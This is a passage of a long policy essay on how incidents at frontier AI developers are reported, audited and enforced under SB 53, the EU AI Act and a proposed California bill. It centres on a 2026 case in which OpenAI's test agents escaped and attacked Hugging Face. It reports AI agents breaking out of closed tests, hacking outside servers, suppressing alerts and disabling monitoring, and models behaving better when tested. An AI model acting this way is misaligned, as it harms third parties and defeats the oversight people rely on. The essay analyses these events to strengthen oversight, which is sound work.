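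Anonymity will be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots, mechanics and controllers can send reports to NASA, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of 700 agents attacking another company would identify OpenAI at once. Developers would have to rely on a promise that the authority won't use their reports against them. That promise should have exceptions, as it does in aviation. A developer that deliberately switched off its monitors to meet a deadline should still be penalized, even if it reported the incident.

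The best evidence on how many incidents go unreported comes from medicine. A 2000 review cited by Hochberg estimated that 50% to 96% of adverse medical events went unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' own systems had missed about 86% of the events that harmed patients in a government insurance programme. Fear of blame was part of the reason, but for most of the missed events, staff hadn't thought there was anything to report. The people who traced OpenAI's June alert to its agents and let the test continue may have made a similar mistake. A list of plain examples, such as "an agent reached the internet from a closed test", would probably help staff more than a legal definition.

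The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. A hospital whose reports double may have become more dangerous, or its staff may just be reporting incidents more honestly. In June 2022, the American road-safety regulator published its first crash figures for driving systems. Of 392 crashes involving systems that assist a human driver, Tesla had reported 273. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data back automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The regulator warned readers not to rank companies by these totals. Likewise, an AI developer that monitors all its tests will find and report more incidents than one that monitors few.

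A compulsory report can leave out the most important fact, as a case from automated driving shows. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator did not mention the dragging, and the company later paid penalties for the omission. Officials could discover it because there was an injured woman, many witnesses and a video. By contrast, when AI agents misbehave inside a developer's computers, the developer may hold all the evidence.

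In US aviation, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It decides what to examine and can demand documents, but it cannot fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers help it with technical questions. Courts may not use its conclusions about a crash's cause in claims for damages, which gives the companies less reason to withhold information.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had less freedom. OpenAI chose to admit METR and Redwood Research, and limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated. A public investigator would have started there. The researchers' work was still valuable because it produced the evidence about disguised commands.

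### Combining the sources, and finding people to read them

Compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public each reveal incidents that the others miss. A legal duty applies even to companies that would prefer not to report, but it works only for events that legislators can define in advance and authorities can verify. A voluntary scheme that protects those who report suits near misses, which are hard to define and which companies can easily hide. Reports from victims, users and researchers can reveal incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

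The last of these would have mattered in July. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did but didn't know who was behind it, and OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet but didn't know where they later went. An authority that held both accounts could have compared them within days. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review their reports, while it must review those from developers. Under the Code, signatories must tell users and businesses about any direct channels for reporting. Hugging Face was neither a user nor a customer in OpenAI's test, so it might never have received such a notice, although the Code's wording also includes other third parties.

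The usual objection is that regulators will receive more reports than they can use. The EU unit that supervises frontier developers had 36 people when its powers began in August 2026, according to The Next Web, and reading incident reports is a small part of its work. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code had asked for a safety unit of 100. Large numbers of trivial reports can do harm if they delay the response to one that needs an answer the same day. By the end of the 2010s, England's health service was receiving more than two million patient-safety reports a year, too many for any staff to study each in depth.

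Whether AI reports become unmanageable depends mainly on how the rules define a reportable incident. If six developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, an authority would receive 480 reports, or about nine a week, which a unit of 36 people could read properly. If developers had to report every alert from every monitor, they could send 480 reports in an hour, and few would be worth reading.

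Existing reporting schemes have ways to keep the volume of reports manageable. The Code lets a company put several similar incidents in one report. Under the American rules on driverless vehicles, companies must report serious crashes promptly and many lesser ones in a monthly list. NASA's analysts look at every report but fully process only a minority, and they send out a quick warning when a report describes an urgent hazard. An AI authority could likewise ask for a short standard form on each near miss and monthly counts of the most common kinds, and demand the full analysis only when something looks new or dangerous.

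Someone still has to sort incident information and decide what looks dangerous. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to do this among the early choices that will affect California for years. They also say the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. Too little information is the more pressing problem now, since OpenAI had no duty to report the most widely discussed AI incident of 2026 to California. It would be safer to start with a broad duty and narrow it once officials know which reports they never use than to wait for another attack to show what the present definition leaves out.

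## Checking what developers say: audits, outside testing and whistleblowers

Almost everything in an incident report or a published safety plan comes from the developer, which chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to mention. Suppose a developer tells the authorities that its new model broke into a test network in 17% of attempts. The developer may be reporting honestly, but the figure could still be too low because its testers gave up early or the model would have done better with different tools. An official who reads the report has nothing to compare the figure with. California can penalise the developer for a false figure, but only after somebody discovers that it is false.

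An auditor who reads Alpha's records might find that it made 40 attempts instead of the 200 in its plan. An outside tester could repeat the test and get 26%. An employee may know that a manager stopped the testing because the score was approaching the 20% limit. Neither the records nor any test would show that reason.

### Following a plan and having a good one

An auditor can check whether Alpha followed its plan by looking at dated test logs, the score, the safety margin, the name of whoever approved the release and the list of customers, which is similar to the work accountants do. Checking whether the plan works means finding out whether a model that scores 17% is too weak to help attackers, and whether a criminal could pass as a vetted customer. The auditor may need to hire skilled hackers or apply for access under a false name.

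Illinois will require only the simpler check when its annual audits begin in 2028. An auditor doing that check at OpenAI in June 2026 would have reported the missing monitors only if OpenAI's own plan had promised them.

In its May review, METR (2026) assessed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models at the time posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published the report on time would have missed these problems. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

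In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but gives her own views, doubts that anyone can yet audit the most serious safety claims. She argues that companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. She wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do, before anyone talks of verifying claims.

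Her argument is convincing for broad claims such as "this model will not try to evade us", but auditors can already test some safeguards directly. For example, an auditor could plant 100 simulated break-in attempts in a developer's logs and count how many the developer's monitors flag. The result would show whether the monitors were on and roughly how well they worked, though it would not prove the model safe.

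### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Financial auditing has a long record of conflicts of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. A strict audit would have put both fees at risk. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect audits, but companies still pay their own auditors.

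An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies don't choose and pay their own auditors. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were above it. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and re-measured a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

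The same problem could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. A large accounting firm loses little of its income when one client leaves, whereas an audit firm that serves six frontier developers loses about a sixth. Under the White House's Joint Commitment, each company picks its own auditor.

California has begun to set rules for AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

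Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given a METR team access much like an employee's, and it also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models, a kind of business relationship that American rules bar financial auditors from having with a client.

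METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but an auditor can depend on a developer in other ways. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

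The criticism that METR is too friendly to developers is hard to reconcile with its published work, which criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and again in November. The objection that METR lacks authority is much stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators like METR to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but an AI developer, unlike a bank, can send its evaluators away.

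### The Assure Act

A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would have the state, rather than the company, choose the evaluator. The state would assign "embedded evaluators", independent examiners who work inside the developer, to every company that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

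The Assure Act, or AB 1, would amend SB 53 in several other ways:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to cover the losses of control of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report one, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.
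- Whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill also lowers the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. It would therefore cover Alpha's model from the European example. Its spending test would also cover well-funded companies with little revenue, which SB 53's revenue test misses.

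State assignment of evaluators resembles the Gujarat experiment, since evaluators who don't owe their jobs to the developer have less to lose by reporting bad news. They would also be in place before anything went wrong. An evaluator inside OpenAI in late May 2026 could have seen the same warning signs the staff saw, but might not have raised the alarm either.

Embedded evaluators could fail to prevent harm if nobody acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, government supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. The power to issue emergency orders may therefore prove as important as the evaluators. Evaluators who spend years beside the same engineers may also come to see things as the engineers do. Moving them between companies would help, though each company would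 worry about them taking confidential information to its rivals.

The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill and the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz, who endorses it on the assumption that legislators fix its technical faults. He expects opponents to object that it favours established companies, but its main burdens fall on those companies, and a start-up that spends less than $100 million a year would have no evaluators. Congress may be a bigger obstacle. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act, if Congress adopts it as written, could conflict with some of California's new proposals on testing and control.

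### What outside testers can see

Outside testing normally happens shortly before a model's release. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its work assessing how far Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, could carry out AI research. METR had access for ten business days, through the same kind of connection that customers use but with the model's written reasoning visible. It ran a few tests of its own in that time but relied on Anthropic for most of its evidence. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

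The arrangement is useful but easy to overrate. METR could check a few of Anthropic's claims by experiment and ask probing questions about the rest. If a company had left a bad result out of its 212 scores, METR might not have known. A tester in that position also doesn't learn whether the developer monitors its models during training or how it guards their weights. Bengio and colleagues warned that a model may also recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use.

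Government institutes face similar limits, but they can use classified knowledge of how real attackers work, as the NSA does in its tests of hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models by agreement with the developers, so a company that dislikes the terms can refuse, or hand over the model a few days before launch. The European Commission, by contrast, has a legal power to demand access.

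Evaluators see far more from inside a company. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from cases marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot shows that competing companies can give the same outside evaluator access and let it publish its findings. However, OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face four months later, and a month-long assessment can't detect that a team has switched off a safeguard after the assessment ends.

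### METR's November reviews of Anthropic

METR's next inside look was at a more sensitive subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before safeguards or regulators are ready.

METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

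Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On an index that combines many tests, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

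METR also compared two versions of the risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR could read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

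The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will treat its progress as dramatically accelerated when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the reviews, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold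 because of what it expected from future models.

The difference between the two versions would have been hard to catch under any disclosure law. The best estimate was 1.97, so "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true, and SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The careful wording still gave readers the wrong impression, which was noticed only because an outsider had the private report.

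Readers still can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

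Anthropic has a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would intensify the race. That reason doesn't apply to a government office that can keep secrets. A law could let companies redact the public version of an evaluator's report but require the evaluator to send the full version to the authorities, so that officials would not have to trust METR or Anthropic.

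### Whistleblowers in California and Europe

METR knew which records to ask for partly because employees explained what the figures meant. Staff can also go directly to an authority, but they risk losing their jobs and, often, valuable shares in the company. SB 53 and EU law both forbid retaliation, but on different terms. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

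| | California's SB 53 | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
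| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company's own channel or a public authority |
| Going to the press | No protection under the act | Protection in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger |
| Proof in court | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the employer must then prove it would have acted anyway | The employer must prove that it had other grounds |

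SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update them monthly on any investigation. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous online channel since November 2025.

The definition of an employee in SB 53, California's AI law, leaves out many people who might see a problem first. An engineer who finds that an AI agent crashed a server has no protection under the law unless safety is part of the job. A contractor who tests models for dangerous answers is also unprotected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but dangerous practices are often legal, so employees who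 report them may not be protected.

The subject matter is also narrow. A concern only that agents might break into one company's servers would probably not meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. The employee could still report a departure from the company's published framework, but only if the framework is specific enough to violate. A vague safety plan therefore protects a company from reports by its own staff as well as from enforcement by the Attorney General.

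The EU's rules are broader but will reach fewer of the people who build frontier models, because most of them work in the United States under American employment law.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the two accounts of the dismissals.

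OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups with a different explanation. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers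 also feared that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee can mishandle secrets while doing safety work, and a company can enforce a real policy more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by describing the breach in general terms.

If Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 would probably not help him, because the act protects disclosures to government authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is a private non-profit. Evaluators depend on candid conversations with staff, and whatever the true reason for the dismissals, an OpenAI employee might reasonably answer METR's questions more cautiously after them. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell. The evaluators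 would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the company would lose little that it is entitled to protect.

### Too few auditors, and the cost of a bad audit

METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to answer one main question about one company. If six developers each needed four such investigations a year, the work would take about 650 person-weeks, or roughly 15 full-time staff. A government could afford to pay that many people, but would have difficulty finding 15 who understand frontier models well enough, because developers want the same people and can offer them much more money. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors.

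When qualified auditors are scarce, legislators are tempted to accept whoever is available, but an audit by someone who can't recognise a problem may be worse than none. Suppose 20 of every 100 developers have a serious gap in their safeguards. If the regulator's own inspections find half of these gaps, ten remain. Suppose instead that a weak audit comes first and finds only a fifth of them, leaving 16. If the regulator then inspects less because of the clean reports, and finds only a tenth of those 16, more than 14 remain. Customers also feel safer, although a clean report from this auditor lowers the chance of a gap only from 20% to about 17%.

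If a system had 20 gaps, an audit that found 80% of them would leave only four for the regulator to look for. Governments therefore need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. The Gujarat researchers re-measured a sample of readings, and a regulator could send a second team, unannounced, to repeat part of an AI audit. It could also plant known faults, with the developer's agreement, and count how many the auditor found.

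Cotra argues that requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and explain their analysis would help other scientists see which of them are competent, and would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. She concedes that trade secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. At a minimum, an auditor can list what it asked for and did not get, so that readers do not mistake an unexamined safeguard for a sound one.

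Legislators could also limit what an audit is allowed to certify. An auditor with four weeks and no access to unreleased models can confirm that Alpha ran the tests it promised, but should not be allowed to certify that Alpha's models are safe. Higher pay, perhaps funded by a levy on developers like the one that funds New York's new office, would attract more people who can do the harder work of assessing safety. Until enough of these people are available, a state with a small budget would do better to examine two randomly chosen developers thoroughly each year than to examine every developer badly.

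## Enforcement: powers, penalties and the first cases

Suppose an auditor finds that Alpha made only 40 attempts at its hacking test, instead of the 200 in its published plan, before selling the model to everyone. The auditor can report this but can't punish Alpha. A public authority has to take over, and its case can fail at any of five stages.

The authority first has to learn of the breach, and if the law doesn't provide for routine checks, that depends on somebody reporting it. It then needs evidence, most of which sits on Alpha's own computers. Alpha can answer slowly, hand over what is already public or black out the important parts. Next, the authority has to prove that Alpha broke a rule. That is easy if Alpha promised 200 attempts in its plan, but much harder if it promised only "appropriate" testing. Even if the authority proves a breach, a fine may be too small, or an order may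 concern a model that Alpha has already replaced. Finally, Alpha can appeal, and a court may cancel the decision years later.

These risks multiply. If an authority has a 30% chance of detecting the breach, a 70% chance of then getting the evidence, a 60% chance of proving its case and an 80% chance of keeping its fine on appeal, Alpha will pay about 10% of the time. With a $600 million fine, the expected penalty is $60 million, well above the $38 million that Alpha stood to gain by skipping the tests in its race with Beta. But if Alpha pays five years later and can earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, that penalty is worth only about $37 million today, and skipping the tests is profitable again.

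### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has had legal powers for most of these stages since 2 August 2026 and exercises them mainly through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information from Alpha and set a deadline. If these aren't enough to establish whether Alpha has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and Alpha has to provide access, including to source code if necessary. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts.

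If the Commission finds a problem, it can require Alpha to correct the problem, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Alpha can offer commitments instead, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine is 3% of Alpha's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure raises the maximum for developers with a turnover below €500 million, whom a 3% fine may not deter. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the act's duties on general-purpose models. It can also fine a developer for refusing access, ignoring an order or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The power to fine for such information is useful when the Commission is gathering evidence, because it doesn't first have to prove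 that the developer's model was dangerous.

The maximum fine of 3% of turnover is low by EU standards. The limit is 4% under the EU's data-protection law, 6% under its law on online platforms and 10% under its competition rules. Restricting a model's sale could cost a developer more than a fine. If Alpha has an annual turnover of $20 billion and earns a fifth of it in Europe, three months off the European market would cost it about $1 billion in revenue, compared with a maximum fine of $600 million.

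A restriction can also work faster than a fine, as an Italian case under data-protection law showed. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and an age check. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI contested the fine. But a restriction also hurts customers. A hospital or bank that has built its services on Alpha's model would lose them through no fault of its own, so officials will hesitate to use this power except against a serious danger.

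### The year of dialogue, and the people to follow it up

For the first year of the duties on general-purpose models, the AI Office could ask developers questions but couldn't punish them for refusing to answer. It promised to treat companies as acting in good faith if they had signed the Code of Practice but not yet carried out all of it.

Starting this way was defensible, because officials had never supervised frontier developers and needed to learn how they worked, and engineers talk more freely when nobody is building a case against them. But when OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents in the summer, the office judged the documents insufficient. A year of friendly contact had not given the companies enough reason to volunteer what officials needed.

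The office's unit for frontier developers had 36 people when the powers began. The AI Office as a whole employs well over 100 people, but many of them promote the use of AI or fund research. If an investigation of one developer occupied six people for a year, two investigations would take a third of the unit, and the rest would still have to read every other developer's frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. The Commission has set aside about €9 million for outside technical work on AI safety, and the scientific panel has expertise that the civil service lacks, but outside experts can't decide whether a company broke the law. A developer under investigation can also put more lawyers on its case than the unit has staff.

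### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office made its first formal demands in October 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the office had sent them to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. The demands covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

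*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission may open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. It also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The answer could affect the case, because the act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company, but its founders are French and it has a large office in Paris.

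Formal proceedings could take years. The Commission's first complete case under its law on online platforms, against the social network X, began in December 2023 and ended with a €120 million fine in December 2025. An AI case that took as long would finish around the end of 2028, after the companies had replaced the models involved several times. The Commission would therefore do better to seek orders about practices, such as monitoring every test of hacking ability, than orders about a particular model.

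The timing of the attack on Hugging Face also makes it harder to fine OpenAI. The company's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks began in August 2025, but the act's article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. OpenAI can argue that the Commission may not fine it for something it did in July, since EU law generally forbids a heavier punishment than the law provided at the time of the offence. The Commission could reply that an inadequate risk assessment was a continuing breach that lasted into August. It could also order corrections instead of a fine, since these don't punish past conduct.

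### Whether an escape from a test counts as research

OpenAI's and Anthropic's best defence may be Article 2 of the act, which exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers both companies' incidents because the agents got out during tests.

Under an exception in the article, the act still covers "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. The agents did end up on real companies' servers, but OpenAI meant to keep them in a closed environment. A judge would have to stretch the definition to include an accidental escape.

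The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, whose duties extend to risks from a model's development. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, OpenAI broke the law by failing to assess what its tests might do to others, even if the tests were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission of a model above the computing threshold supports this reading, because it usually applies long before release.

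The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market. If some of the agents ran on models the companies were already selling in Europe, the companies could hardly describe their tests of those models as pre-release work. But this argument would not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Legislators had good reason to exempt research, since a university group might otherwise need a compliance department before it could try a new training method. But few university experiments involve hundreds of agents that can break into other companies' computers. If the companies win this argument, the EU could keep the exemption for ordinary research and end it for models above the systemic-risk threshold, whose developers already have to notify the Commission. That would require an amendment, and the last one, the Digital Omnibus, mostly loosened the act.

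### California's case against OpenAI

California reached court sooner. At the end of September, the state's justice department served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a formal investigation already under way (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". The claim that OpenAI misled the public falls mainly under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the claim that it endangered the public falls mainly under public nuisance law.

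The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the company's statements.

This makes OpenAI's safety statements a legal risk. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the company assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests. It also described robust monitoring and test environments that could stop models from breaking out. OpenAI has since admitted that its automated monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. If the state can produce a definite promise to monitor such tests, OpenAI will have trouble explaining it. Courts are more forgiving of statements such as "we take safety seriously",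 which they regard as ordinary boasting. Like SB 53, this law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

Public nuisance is an old legal idea that originally covered things like blocked roads and foul smells. In California it applies to conduct that substantially and unreasonably harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older Californian homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. That may be why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards and calls the attack foreseeable.

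The state's difficulty is that lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas OpenAI's agents are known to have harmed only a limited number of organisations. The complaint lists databases of computer code, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information, but otherwise relies on what might happen. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports the state's fear that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge will have to decide whether a risk to everyone can be a nuisance when most people have not yet been harmed.

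OpenAI can also argue that it has already dealt with the danger. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The state can point to OpenAI's own later disclosures in response. According to Boone, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures suggest that turning the monitors on was necessary but may not be enough.

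Pusateri's complaint that California has singled out OpenAI has some support. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But a practice can be unfair or dangerous even if a whole industry follows it, and an authority with limited staff has to start with one company. OpenAI was a natural choice after the largest known incident.

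### The remedies, and SB 53's absence

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful under another law. The allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies is close to a claim of such a breach. But it would show a breach only if those policies were in OpenAI's published framework and concerned catastrophic risk. The state's emergency office had also already decided that the attack was not a reportable incident.

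California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. It also seeks civil penalties and "abatement", an order to remove the nuisance. Barmann also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title refers only to penalties and orders of this kind.

The profits will be hard to calculate, since a research model that OpenAI never sold earned nothing directly. The state would have to show that unsafe tests helped OpenAI develop or release other models sooner. An order to change practices could be more useful. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of hacking ability and let an independent expert check that it did, then after another failure the state would only have to show that the monitors were off, not argue about what was reasonable.

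SB 53 offers less, as the table shows. It compares the powers that public authorities have against a large developer.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | California's Unfair Competition Law | Federal Trade Commission Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum financial penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment | Usually none for a first deceptive practice; just over $50,000 per violation of an earlier order |
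| Power to change conduct | Corrections, restrictions on sale, recall | None beyond the fine | Court order | Order, often lasting 20 years |
| Who decides first | The Commission | A judge | A judge | The agency or a judge |
| What the authority must prove | Breach of a duty in the act, intentional or negligent | Missing document or report, false statement, or departure from the published framework | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Unfair or deceptive practice |

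A developer with revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The $2,500 penalty is even smaller, but it applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts them. If each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be $200,000. If the court counted each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, it could be $2.5 billion. Either count could be wrong. In a case about surgical mesh, Johnson & Johnson ended up owing California about $302 million at $1,250 a violation, because the courts counted its misleading communications separately and found more than 240,000 of them.

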